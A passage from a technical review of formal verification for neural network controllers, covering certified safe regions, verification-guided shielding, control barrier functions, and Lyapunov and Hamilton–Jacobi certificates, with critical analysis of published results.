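The fast solver can certify a region that contains violations, whereas the usual incomplete verifier errs by certifying too small a region. Chehade and colleagues say that the complementarity form replaces an NP-hard problem with one whose solving time grows polynomially with the number of neurons, but this is the time needed to find a local solution. Accepting a local solution makes the solver fast but also loses the guarantee, because a closer violation may exist. A method that always found the nearest violation in polynomial time could also decide in polynomial time whether a region contains any violation, which is an NP-complete problem.

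The paper claims global optimality only if every neuron recorded as active or inactive keeps that state throughout the ball. The small network meets this condition with centre 2, because the solver finds 3 and neither neuron changes state inside the ball (1, 3). With centre 0.5 the condition fails, because the first neuron switches off below 1, and a user who checks the condition will reject the ball. But the condition also fails for the correct ball (−1, 3) around 1, where both neurons change state. More neurons change state inside larger balls, so the condition is least likely to hold for the balls that LEVIS is meant to find.

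A better safeguard is to check the finished ball with a sound verifier, as with boxes proposed by sampling. If the verifier finds a violation, the distance from the ball's center to that violation becomes a smaller candidate for the radius. Each candidate requires one ordinary verification, which is feasible for a box with a few inputs.

### Speed on image networks

Chehade and colleagues found the fast solver to be 7.82 and 2.93 times as fast as the full mixed-integer program on image classifiers with 894 neurons. These measurements match neither the speed-up of up to 6 that they claim in the paper's abstract nor the speed-up of up to 17 that they claim in the abstract on the official proceedings page.

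The count of 894 makes the networks look larger than they are, because it includes the digit classifier's 784 inputs and 10 outputs as well as its two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Only the 100 hidden neurons need binary variables, a third as many as in one ACAS Xu network. The count can't be right for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because each of that dataset's small colour photographs has 3,072 input values.

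Chehade and colleagues report that the fast solver's result differed from the true optimum by at most 0.004 in their experiments. This is reassuring for the networks they tested but does not guarantee a similarly small error for others. Even an error of 0.004 may not be negligible. In the 2024 paper, changing pixel values by 0.1 was enough to make the network classify an image of a 7 as a 3. If both figures are on the same scale, 0.004 is 4 per cent of that change.

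That example also shows how little of the input space a ball covers when there are many inputs. If every pixel can range from 0 to 1, a box that allows each to change by 0.1 either way fills 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Such a ball for an image network describes the surroundings of one picture, whereas one ball covered the whole training range for the grid with three loads.

Three members of the LEVIS team later addressed the missing guarantee in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi et al., 2026). The paper describes verification with complementarity constraints as incomplete and proves that any solution it finds gives only an upper bound on the minimum of f. By the same reasoning, the distance to a violation is only an upper bound on the radius. The paper's verifier, also called E-Globe, combines these upper bounds with lower bounds from β-CROWN, a bound-propagation method, and splits on neurons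 until the two bounds nearly meet. It declares a region safe only if the lower bound is positive. E-Globe was tested on fixed regions around digit images and photographs, so it provides the missing guarantee but does not search for balls. The same combination would work for radii, with a lower bound on the distance to the nearest violation as the certified radius.

### Model selection and control remain untested

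Chehade and colleagues give model selection and the design of reliable controllers as reasons to look for large certified regions, but their experiments test neither use. The experiments compare ways of computing a ball for a given network, not different networks trained for the same task, and none of the networks controls a system in a closed loop. The paper leaves control to future work, and no follow-up that tests LEVIS for either purpose seems to have appeared by October 2026.

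Besides the problems with region size as a score, selecting models by radius would have to account for where the search stops. LEVIS-α may stop in a large open area for one network and in a narrow neck for another, so a difference in radius may reflect luck in the search. Using the same fixed centre for every network avoids this. For the power grid, a developer could compute the exact ball around the normal demands for each candidate network and reject those whose ball does not contain the expected range of demand.

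Other researchers have used certification in control design without searching for balls. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) aims to keep a grid stable after a disturbance. An optimiser chooses generator outputs and how much renewable power to cut off, using a neural network to assess stability. α,β-CROWN then checks whether that assessment holds when renewable output and demand vary. The method uses the result to adjust the safety margin, then runs the optimiser again. On a modified model of a 500-bus grid in South Carolina, this produced verified decisions at only slightly higher cost. The forecast uncertainty determines the region to certify, so no search is needed.

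*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller to make the certified volume as large as possible and verifies the result with α,β-CROWN. LEVIS instead searches for the safe region of a network that has already been trained, without changing the network.

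## Switching on a shield outside the verified region, 2024 to 2025

A map of the safe set shows where a network fails, but the machine still has to act there. Discarding every imperfect network is rarely an option, since Corsi and colleagues found no fully safe agent among hundreds. In 2024 they published an alternative that lets the network act alone where it has been proven safe and checks its actions everywhere else. The earlier hybrid ACAS Xu design followed the same principle, using stored parts of the lookup table as its fallback.

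### What a shield does at each step

A shield sits between the controller and the machine. At each step, it receives the current input and the network's proposed action and checks them against the specification. It passes on an acceptable action unchanged and replaces any other with one that meets the specification. For example, if an obstacle is close on the left and the network proposes a left turn, the shield may substitute a right turn. The shield checks only the action, so the network can be of any size or quality.

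Engineers often write the specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of steps with operators such as "always" and "next". A synthesis program then builds the shield by solving a game in which the environment picks the input and the shield picks the action in each round. The program looks for a strategy that meets the specification whatever the environment does. Classic synthesis handles only true-or-false statements, but Corsi and colleagues used a newer extension that also handles real numbers, such as distances.

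The drawback is that the shield adds computing time while the machine runs. In Particle World, the task of crossing a two-dimensional arena, synthesis took only 2.7 seconds, but the shield then had to check every step. Episodes took 31 to 40 times as long as with the network alone, although the shield overrode only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. The slowdown is this large partly because the network is tiny, with 448 connections between neurons, and partly because the team gave the shield 1,000 formulas to check.

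Even 5 per cent is a surprisingly high override rate for agents that collide in fewer than 1 per cent of trials without a shield. This may be because an agent stopped at a wall keeps proposing the same step, so one avoided collision leads to many overrides.

### Finding where the shield can stay off

Verification-guided shielding has five steps, and all but the last take place before the machine runs:

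1. **Split.** ε-ProVe, the sampling tool, divides the domain into boxes that it judges safe and boxes that it does not.
2. **Verify.** The verifier Marabou checks every box judged safe. If it finds a violation, the box moves to the unsafe list.
3. **Cluster.** A clustering algorithm merges unsafe boxes into fewer, larger regions. In Particle World there were about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average before this step.
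4. **Simplify.** A solver rewrites the unsafe regions as one short logical formula.
5. **Run.** At each step, the program tests whether the input lies in an unsafe region and activates the shield only if it does.

The evaluation left out the fourth step, because the formula was slightly slower to check than the list of regions.

The second step certifies the estimated region, with two reservations. First, the published listing removes a box from the safe list only when Marabou finds a violation, so a box on which Marabou timed out would stay on the list. This cannot have happened in Particle World, where the limit was three hours per box and the whole verification took less than that. Second, the team typically counted a wrong action as a violation only if it won by a certain margin, so the region where the shield is off may contain inputs on which a wrong action scores highest by less than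 that margin.

Clustering the unsafe boxes is safe because merging can only enlarge the unsafe regions. For the small network from the first section, four rounds of halving certify the interval [−0.875, 2.875] and leave four boxes for the shield to cover: [−2, −1.25], [−1.25, −0.875], [2.875, 3.25] and [3.25, 4]. Merging neighbours leaves two intervals and covers no extra inputs. Merging those two intervals gives [−2, 4], the whole domain, so the shield runs all the time. The shield is on at every violation in both cases, so a crude merge adds running time but doesn't reduce safety. Merging the safe boxes in the same way would be unsound, because a merged box could include violations that lie between them.

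An input may be on neither list, for example because it is outside the domain. A program that searches only the unsafe list will leave the shield off for such an input. A more cautious program searches the safe list and turns the shield on unless the input is on it.

### What the experiments measured

The table shows the five Particle World agents. Overhead is the time per episode relative to the network alone.

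| Seed | Steps overridden by a permanent shield, per cent | Guided shield active, per cent of steps | Overhead, permanent shield | Overhead, guided shield | Hours of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.6 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 14.1 | 1.44 |
| 66 | 5.6 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 13.1 | 2.01 |
| 239 | 5.3 | 44.5 | 36.3 | 21.5 | 2.17 |
| 251 | 11.0 | 37.6 | 31.1 | 13.2 | 2.26 |
| 258 | 10.9 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 13.9 | 2.23 |

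Guided shielding cut the time per episode by 41 to 65 per cent. The proofs took far longer than the other preparatory steps. Splitting took four to eight minutes, and clustering took at most about four.

With a perfect map, the shield would be active only at violations, or in roughly the share of steps that the permanent shield overrode. The guided shield was active three to eight times as often. The excess comes from boxes that contain both safe and unsafe inputs and from merging boxes, but the experiments do not separate the two causes.

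In the second task, Mapless Navigation, a robot receives seven distance readings and the position of its target, and can drive and turn at the same time. For three of the five agents, the shield was active in only 1.3 to 3.4 per cent of steps, and the overhead fell from about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 1.8. For the other two, the shield was active in more than half of the steps, and the overhead fell only to about 3.5.

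This task had the lowest overheads in the study, but its results come with a weaker guarantee. To save time, the team skipped formal verification, so the shield was off in an estimated region rather than a certified one. Even when it is on, the shield cannot rule out every collision, because its five rules cover only what the sensors can detect, and an obstacle may stand between two distance beams.

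### What the membership test costs

Before every action, the program must check whether the current input lies in a listed region. With 60,000 boxes and two limits for each of eight inputs, a simple search may take up to 960,000 comparisons, while running the network takes 448 multiplications. Without clustering, the check could take longer than running the shield.

Corsi and colleagues did not report the cost of the test separately, but their figures allow an estimate. Let one run of the network take 1 unit of time, the shield s and the test m, and let a be the share of steps in which the shield is active. The overhead is then

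- 1 + s with a permanent shield;
- 1 + m + a·s with a guided shield.

For seed 12, the first formula gives s = 39. The second gives 14.1 = 1 + m + 0.286·39, so m is about 1.9, and the test takes about twice as long as the network. The same calculation gives values of m from 0.9 to 4.8 for the five agents in Particle World and from 0.3 to 0.7 in Mapless Navigation. The calculation assumes that episodes have the same number of steps with both kinds of shield, which is only roughly true.

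Guided shielding saves time only if m < (1 − a)·s. For seed 12, this means the shield must take more than about 2.7 times as long as the network. Corsi and colleagues state that the number of formulas does not affect the relative gain, but this holds only while the shield is much slower than the test. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) acknowledge that the overhead falls only if the test is faster than the shield. They applied guided shielding to larger robot controllers but did not measure the overhead.

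A faster test follows ε-ProVe's tree of cuts from the whole domain down to a single box, with one comparison per cut. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses another, which rounds the state to a grid point and looks up the answer. The lookup time hardly depends on the number of regions, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

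All these savings are in the average computing time per step. Guided shielding reduces energy use and frees the processor for other tasks, but it does not permit a slower computer, because every step must finish before a deadline and the slowest step now includes the network, the test and the shield. The slow steps also occur mostly near danger, where a late action does the most harm.

### An action that is itself safe

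A shield can replace a bad action only if an acceptable one exists. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) call a shield proper if it has an acceptable action for every observation and every record of past steps. Before the machine runs, they use a program to check whether the rules can ever leave the shield without an acceptable action.

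Testing is a poor substitute for the offline check because it can miss cases where the shield runs out of permitted actions. One rule forbids a robot to repeat an action in a place where it has recently tried it. The shield stores a set number of recent steps and treats two actions as the same if they fall into the same cell of a grid. With 100 stored steps and three cells, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells, this never happened in testing, but the offline check showed that it still could. The check may be too strict, however, because it includes states that the robot can never reach.

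The rules that Corsi, Kim and Fox gave their indoor robot do not pass such a check. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. If the three leftmost distance beams all measure less than 0.2 metres, the rules forbid turning left and driving forward. If the three rightmost beams do, the rules forbid turning right and driving forward. If obstacles are that close on both sides, the rules forbid all three actions. The shielded runs had no violations, so this situation probably never arose.

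If a machine has momentum, its shield must permit only actions that lead to states where an acceptable action is still available. In the car-following example, a shield that checks only one decision ahead would let the car hold its speed at a gap of 58, because no crash follows immediately, but by the next decision the car could no longer brake in time. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) builds shields from a set of states in which every state has at least one permitted action and every permitted action leads back into the set, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for environments whose transition probabilities are uncertain.

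Guided shielding therefore requires the verifier to check the same far-sighted specification wherever the shield is off. Otherwise, the network may steer the machine into a state where the shield can no longer keep it safe. Particle World avoids this problem as long as the obstacles stand still, because the agent has no momentum and can always take a shorter step.

### A barrier that slows the approach

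A control barrier function builds this foresight into one inequality. Instead of approving or rejecting actions one by one, it limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of a set. Write the plant as dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)·u, and let h be a smooth function that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Then h is a control barrier function if its gradient ∇h is not zero on the edge and, for every x in the set, some action u satisfies

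∇h(x)·(F(x) + G(x)·u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there, so h may fall quickly deep inside the set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge itself. If every action satisfies the inequality, the set is forward invariant.

Suppose a robot at distance x from a wall controls its speed directly, so that dx/dt = u. With h(x) = x and α(h) = h, the inequality becomes u ≥ −x. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.2 metres, so it never reaches the wall. If the network proposes to approach at 0.5 metres per second from 0.2 metres away, the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality slows the robot by 0.3 metres per second. In general, a quadratic program finds the smallest correction, which is zero if the proposed action already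 satisfies the inequality.

The difficult part is finding h. Some researchers train a second network for the purpose, but a candidate found in this way needs a costly proof of its own, as *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) notes. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, derived the barrier from the places where the trained policy fails:

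1. During training, record the states in which the policy's action led to a collision.
2. After training, define a neighbourhood around each recorded state and a safety rule for it.
3. Use ε-ProVe to list the unsafe regions in each neighbourhood, and treat the remainder as safe.
4. Use these regions to set the distance d that the machine must keep from any obstacle it detects. The barrier is h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d², where p is the machine's position and p_obs the obstacle's.

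The method was tested in simulation on a wheeled robot indoors and a drone boat in water with drift and sensor noise. The policies were trained with PPO and two variants that penalise or limit collisions during training. All of them still collided at the end of training. With the barrier, none collided in 100 test runs, and more runs reached the target. Success may have improved because policies trained to avoid collisions sometimes stop moving, and wherever h is negative, the inequality forces the machine back towards the set.

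On a real robot, the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 per cent and the collision rate fell from 24.9 per cent to zero, averaged over ten runs. Ten collision-free runs are weak evidence, since a robot that collides in a quarter of its runs has a 6 per cent chance of completing ten without a collision.

The experiments also do not show that the enumerated regions contributed anything. The distance d is never smaller than a fixed threshold σ, so the barrier keeps the robot away from every detected obstacle even if the list of unsafe regions is empty. The paper does not include a comparison with d = σ, which would have settled this.

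The published formula for d is hard to use as written. It sets d to the larger of σ and the squared distance to the centre of an unsafe region, so the required distance grows as the machine moves away. At 3 metres from both the obstacle and the centre, d is 9 and h is 9 − 81 = −72, which puts the machine far outside the safe set. The code for the experiments presumably used a different formula.

### Does the enumeration err on the safe side?

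As Marzari and colleagues defined it in 2023, ε-ProVe labels a box unsafe only if every sample in it is a violation, so boxes with mixed samples can remain undecided. If the safe set is the neighbourhood minus the boxes labelled unsafe, it includes all the violations in the undecided boxes. This is the opposite of the error described by Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, who call their use of ε-ProVe conservative because it may label a safe area unsafe but should not label an unsafe area safe.

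In the small network, after four rounds of halving, the boxes that consist entirely of violations are [−2, −1.25] and [3.25, 4]. Removing them leaves (−1.25, 3.25), which still contains a quarter of all violations. Keeping only the boxes judged safe would give [−0.875, 2.875], which contains none. The claim is therefore right only if the team also removed the undecided boxes, a step missing from the description. Even then, each box judged safe by sampling may contain a small share of violations.

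The tool examines only the neighbourhoods of collisions that occurred in training, so it can also miss rare failures elsewhere.

The paper also states a proposition that the resulting set is a valid safe set for a barrier function. The argument is that removing closed sets from a closed and bounded set leaves a closed and bounded set. This is false, since removing [0.4, 0.6] from [0, 1] leaves [0, 0.4) and (0.6, 1], which are not closed. Even a corrected proposition would not prove forward invariance, which also depends on the plant.

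### Back and forth at the border

A shield passes on acceptable actions, so activating it does not by itself disturb the machine. A fallback controller that takes over completely can cause a jump whenever the machine crosses the border of the certified region. If the network steers out of the region and the fallback steers back in, control may switch at almost every step. A common remedy is to return control to the network only when the machine is well inside the region. This delay is harmless as long as the fallback is also safe inside the region.

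Shields can cause a slower kind of oscillation. Kim and colleagues found that, under a shield with only collision rules, robots that would have crashed instead moved back and forth until time ran out. A rule against repeated actions stopped this. They also let the shield choose the permitted turn closest to the one proposed. For a well-trained robot, the success rate was 87 per cent both without a shield and with only the collision rules. It rose to 90 per cent with the rule against repetition and 92 per cent with the closest turn.

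The effect was larger for a robot without its distance readings. It crashed in 78 per cent of runs without a shield. With the collision rules it no longer crashed, but it reached the target in only 40 per cent of runs. The other two measures raised this to 47 and then 69 per cent, but the robot hit obstacles between the beams in about 1 per cent of runs.

A barrier function avoids abrupt changes near the border because its correction starts at zero and grows as the machine gets closer. None of the studies measured how often control switched or how rough the motion was, so their results reflect rapid switching only through its effect on success.

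### How much performance is lost

A shield guarantees an acceptable action, but not the best one. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the 2024 method, but they report only times, not how many shielded agents still reached their target.

Corsi, Kim and Fox did measure the loss. Their controllers have two parts. A large pretrained model reduces images and instructions to a short list of numbers. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons uses this list and distance readings or the robot's position to compute the action. Only the small network has to be checked, but the check must cover every possible list, so the result also covers cases where the large model represents the scene incorrectly. They used ε-ProVe without a verifier, so the regions are again estimated.

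| Task | Domain judged safe, per cent | Success without shield, per cent | Success with shield, per cent | Steps overridden, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated playground | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.09 |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 0.12 |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA model | 91.2 | 80.1 | 68.2 | 1.13 |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 0.74 |

The shield removed all violations. It reduced success only slightly in three tasks, but with SmolVLA, an existing model for robot control, success fell by 12 percentage points. Only 2.7 per cent of the unshielded runs had violations, so the shield must also have caused failures in runs that would otherwise have succeeded. One likely reason is that the rules forbid some movements near an obstacle even when the robot would have passed it safely.

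The volume judged safe did not predict the loss, since the SmolVLA controller had a larger safe region than the custom one. Corsi, Kim and Fox prove an upper bound on the loss, which is

T·D·V·R,

where T is the number of steps, V the share of the domain not judged safe, R the highest possible return for an episode and D the peak density of operating time, relative to an even spread. D is always at least 1. Even for the playground, T·V is 500·0.006 = 3, so the bound permits a loss of three times the highest possible return. It is looser still for the other tasks and so gives no information about any of them.

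They also tested a physical robot in 18 runs. It reached its target in 61.1 per cent of runs both with and without the shield, but the collision rate fell from 27.8 per cent to zero with it. For this robot, ε-ProVe took only 100 samples per box instead of 3,500. The paper still claims, with 97.6 per cent confidence, that violations make up at most 0.5 per cent of the accepted volume. But a box with 0.5 per cent violations passes 100 random tests with a probability of 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 per cent. The evidence that the shield could stay off was therefore much weaker for the real robot than for the simulated ones.

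## Certified regions that the controlled system cannot leave, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, several groups used a verifier while training controllers and safety certificates together, until the certified region was forward invariant, meaning that a machine that starts inside it stays inside. A shield that switches on at the border of a certified region does not keep the machine inside it.

Most of these papers define the region as the set of states where a function V is below a certain level. The proof has to show that no single step from inside the region can raise V above that level. If V is a Lyapunov function, the system also settles at a target state, whereas a Hamilton–Jacobi value function only requires it to stay within its limits forever.

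### Lyapunov functions

An equilibrium x* is a state in which the closed loop stays put. A Lyapunov function measures the distance from x* in a way that makes the measure fall at every step. Let g(x) be the next state of the closed loop. The conditions on a set S are

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x in S, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in S,

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If S is also forward invariant, V shrinks by at least the factor 1 − κ per step and the state converges to x*. The region of attraction contains all states from which the system converges to x*, so S is a certified part of it.

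In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) choose a box B around the equilibrium and define S as the states in B with V(x) < ρ. The decrease condition keeps V below ρ. They also require the next state g(x) to lie in B, since the state could otherwise jump out of the box. If the box is within the machine's safety limits, a system that starts in S stays safe for all time and converges to the equilibrium.

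For the small network, consider the plant x(t + 1) = x(t) + f(x(t))/2. The state moves towards 3, so V(x) = |x − 3| is a natural choice. Let B be [−2, 4] and κ be 0.1.

| Current state | Next state | V now | V next | Falls by at least 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x < 0 | 2x + 1 | 3 − x | 2 − 2x | only if x ≥ −7/11 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + 1 | 3 − x | 2 − x | always |
| 1 < x ≤ 4 | (x + 3)/2 | \|x − 3\| | \|x − 3\|/2 | always, except at 3, where V is already 0 |

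Since −7/11 is about −0.636, the level ρ = 3.63 works and gives S = (−0.63, 4]. The true region of attraction within the box is (−1, 4]. A smaller κ brings S closer to this region, but the guaranteed convergence is slower.

### Proving the decrease only where it is needed

Earlier methods first proved the decrease condition on the whole box, then took the largest level set that fits inside the box. In the example, the proof fails on [−2, 4] because V rises from 5 to 6 when the system takes one step from −2. The proof succeeds on the smaller box [−0.6, 4], but V is only 1 at the right-hand end, so these methods certify only (2, 4).

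Lujie Yang and colleagues replaced both steps with a single statement about every x in B:

(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) lies in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

A verifier can prove one alternative on some pieces of the box and the other on the rest. States outside S no longer have to meet the decrease condition, and the edge of the box may cut through the level set. A bisection search then finds the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds. In the paper's example with two state variables, the certified region grows by 27 per cent, from a circle to the square around it.

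The proof is most delicate at the equilibrium, where both sides of the decrease condition are zero and the verifier has no margin for loose bounds. The team therefore made α,β-CROWN cut the box there. A tutorial by Li and colleagues from May 2026 uses a tolerance instead. Its example has κ = 0.1 and accepts any step with

V(g(x)) < 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001.

As long as the state stays in the box, repeated steps push V down towards 0.00001, where the two terms balance, but not necessarily to zero. The proof therefore shows that the machine comes very close to its target, but not that it converges to it.

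The tutorial also makes such proofs easier to set up. The user writes the plant, the controller and V as one function, and the verifier bounds that function like any other network. Replacing the Lyapunov condition with another condition usually takes a few lines of code.

### Training the controller and V together

Lujie Yang and colleagues chose forms of V that always satisfy two of the three Lyapunov conditions. V is either a quadratic function or the sum of a network and a term that is positive everywhere except at x*. The controller subtracts its own output at x* so that it gives the right action there. Training only has to satisfy the decrease condition and keep the next state in the box.

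Training runs in rounds. In each round, a gradient search looks for states that break the condition, and training then corrects V and the controller on all the violations found so far. There is no formula for the volume of S, so a second term in the training objective pulls selected states into S. A third term penalises large weights, which makes the later proof easier. The verifier runs only after training, whereas earlier teams called an exact solver in every round to find violations.

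The same method also works when the sensors measure only part of the machine's state. An additional network, the observer, estimates the full state from the sensor readings. V must then depend on both the state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables in the proof.

| System | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state known | 2 | 33 seconds |
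| Vehicle following a path, full state known | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle known | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Drone in a plane, full state known | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Drone in a plane, six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

For the first two systems, the certified region contains every region that the earlier methods in the comparison certified. For the drones, the paper plots two-dimensional slices of the region, which do not show its volume. The new statement was essential for the drones because, with the old requirement on the whole box, the gradient search kept finding violations throughout training.

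The pendulum with only its angle measured was also a hard test because its motor is weak. The motor can exert at most a third of the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum, so it can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Earlier studies had allowed motor torques more than eight times the gravity torque.

The team also ran its verifier on networks trained with DITL, an earlier method that relies on mixed-integer programs. The new verifier took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart-pole with four variables, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for an aircraft with six. While preparing the comparison, the team found that DITL's program had skipped parts of the box for the aircraft. The corrected program failed on that task, so DITL's largest valid result is the cart-pole.

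A successor, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), uses the verifier's techniques during training. Certified training optimises the bounds that a verifier computes for small boxes, whereas a gradient search supplies only single points to train on. The paper again trains V jointly with the controller, and covers both fully measured and estimated states.

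### Staying within limits without settling down

Many machines never settle at a target. A racing car, for example, only has to stay on the track and away from obstacles. Suppose that h(x) ≤ 0 expresses such a constraint. For a given controller, the Hamilton–Jacobi value of a state is the largest value that h will ever take from there:

V(x) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(x(t)), with x(0) = x.

The states with V(x) ≤ 0 are exactly those from which the controller never breaks the constraint.

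The car-following example has a simple formula for V. The gap p must not fall below zero, so h = −p. At closing speed v, full braking with deceleration B uses up v²/(2B) of the gap, so the value is

V = v²/(2B) − p,

and V ≤ 0 is the invariant behind the proved envelope for this car. With B = 100, a closing speed of 100 and a gap of 48, the car currently meets the constraint easily, since h = −48. But V = 2, because even full braking comes too late.

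For most systems V has no formula. The classical method computes it on a grid, which becomes impractical with many state variables, so researchers train networks to approximate it. The exact value satisfies V(x) = max{h(x), V(g(x))}, but training on this equation often fails to converge. They therefore add a discount factor γ just below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·h(x) + γ·max{h(x), V(g(x))}.

Discounting gives less weight to violations further in the future. If γ = 0.99 and h is −1 at every step until a violation in which it reaches 0.1, the discounted value ten steps before the violation is −1 + 1.1·0.99¹⁰, or about −0.005. This value is negative, so the network would learn to classify the state as safe, although a violation is certain. Approximation errors in the network can cause it to classify other unsafe states as safe too.

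Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore do not try to prove that the network's values are correct. (The first author is Yujie Yang; Lujie Yang led the work on Lyapunov functions.) They prove only two conditions, for every state x in the domain:

1. If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0. The set satisfies the constraint.
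2. If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(g(x)) ≤ 0. The next state stays in the set.

Together these conditions make {x : V(x) ≤ 0} a forward invariant set without constraint violations, however inaccurate V is otherwise. A network V that is positive everywhere also satisfies them, because its set is empty, so the size of the set must be measured separately.

### Training until the verifier finds nothing

Yujie Yang and colleagues train the value network in three stages:

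1. **Pre-training.** The network learns the discounted equation from random states. The resulting set is usually invalid.
2. **Search and correction.** A gradient search collects many violations at a time. Where a state in the set breaks the constraint, training raises V. Where a state in the set has a successor outside it, training lowers V at the successor relative to V at the state.
3. **Verification.** When the search stops finding violations, a mixed-integer program looks for any that remain. If it finds one, training returns to the second stage. If none exists, the set is certified.

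For the second condition, the program contains two copies of V, with the controller and the plant between them. All of these must be piecewise linear, so a network that approximates the plant replaces any dynamics that are not.

The team identified three obstacles and found a remedy for each. The first is that violations become rare in higher dimensions and often lie along the border of the set, where an ordinary gradient step easily leaves it. The improved search turns parallel to the border as it approaches, which allows longer steps.

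The second obstacle is that correcting violations tends to shrink the set, sometimes until nothing is left. To counter this, training lowers V at states that satisfy the constraint and enter the set in one step. These states can safely belong to the set because after one step the system is in a region it never leaves.

The third is how long the proof takes, which was over two hours for one fairly small value network with four state variables. During pre-training, the method therefore encourages neighbouring states to activate the same neurons, so that the network has fewer linear pieces to check.

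With these changes, the team certified a set for every task in Cersyve-9, its benchmark of nine control problems. The team preferred mixed-integer programming to α,β-CROWN because the networks were small.

### From single violations to violating regions

A gradient search explores only the area near its starting points. If it misses a violation, it triggers a computationally intensive run of the verifier, which returns a single point, and training starts again. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with a map of the violations. Luca Marzari, one of its authors, had led the work on ε-ProVe.

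The program labels random states according to whether they break either condition and trains a group of decision trees on the labels. Each tree cuts the state space into boxes, and the program keeps the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating. It then draws new states from these boxes, checks each one against the two conditions and trains V on those that break either. If the boxes yield too few violations, it searches near those it has already found. The mixed-integer verifier runs only after several rounds without a new violation.

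If the map omits a violation, the verifier has to run at most one more time, because it must still prove both conditions on the whole domain.

Wang (2023) had already drawn training data from whole regions in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using branch and bound to find the regions of the state space where a barrier function was still unproved. Those regions may contain no violations, whereas the decision trees are used to find actual violations.

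Clement and colleagues compared their method with the gradient search on five tasks. To measure the size of a certified set, they drew 100,000 random states and simulated 100 steps from each, using the controller they had trained V for. They counted a state as feasible if it led to no constraint violation in those steps. The table gives the percentage of feasible states that the certified set contains and the total computing time, both as means and standard deviations over three runs.

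| Task | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, enumeration | Seconds, gradient search | Seconds, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.94 ± 0.15 | 97.39 ± 0.35 | 219 ± 39 | 108 ± 32 |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.26 ± 1.15 | 94.59 ± 0.73 | 5,793 ± 6,569 | 1,287 ± 823 |
| Small racing car | 4 | none | 61.62 ± 10.47 | timed out | 1,729 ± 21 |
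| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.94 ± 4.70 | 45.02 ± 4.81 | 8,326 ± 1,897 | 1,970 ± 1,058 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.02 ± 8.29 | 69.87 ± 2.21 | 7,955 ± 10,340 | 1,732 ± 404 |

The largest gain, 21 percentage points for the robot arm, is well beyond the variation between runs. In the abstract, Clement and colleagues claim larger certified regions on all benchmarks, but the region for the cart-pole was slightly smaller. They explain that the violating regions of the cart-pole have curved borders, which boxes fit badly, so many of the sampled states were useless for training. This is plausible, but a difference of 0.9 points needs no explanation when the standard deviation is almost five. The differences for the pendulum and the unicycle are also too small to mean much.

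The time savings are less uniform than the averages suggest. For the robot arm, a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds around a mean of 7,955 is possible with three runs only if one took more than five hours. The other two must have averaged no more than about 2,100 seconds, close to the average with enumeration. The unicycle figures also imply one very slow run. This fits the argument that missed violations can send training round the loop many times, but it means that the gradient search was often nearly as fast. On the cart-pole, enumeration was consistently faster. (The paper states a time limit of 150 minutes, which cannot have applied to these slow runs as a whole.)

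In a separate test, Clement and colleagues replaced the enumerated boxes with uniform random sampling. For the pendulum, this raised the average number of training rounds from 1,563 to 1,934. For the robot arm, random sampling had not produced a certified set after 5,000 rounds, while enumeration took about 2,100. Violations in six dimensions are apparently too rare for random sampling to find enough of them.

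### A filter around any controller

The certified set belongs to one fixed controller, but another controller can drive the machine. Clement and colleagues call the controller from the proof the backup and the one that normally drives the nominal controller. At each step, the filter predicts the state that would follow the nominal action:

- If V ≤ 0 at that successor, the filter keeps the nominal action.
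- Otherwise, it uses the backup's action.

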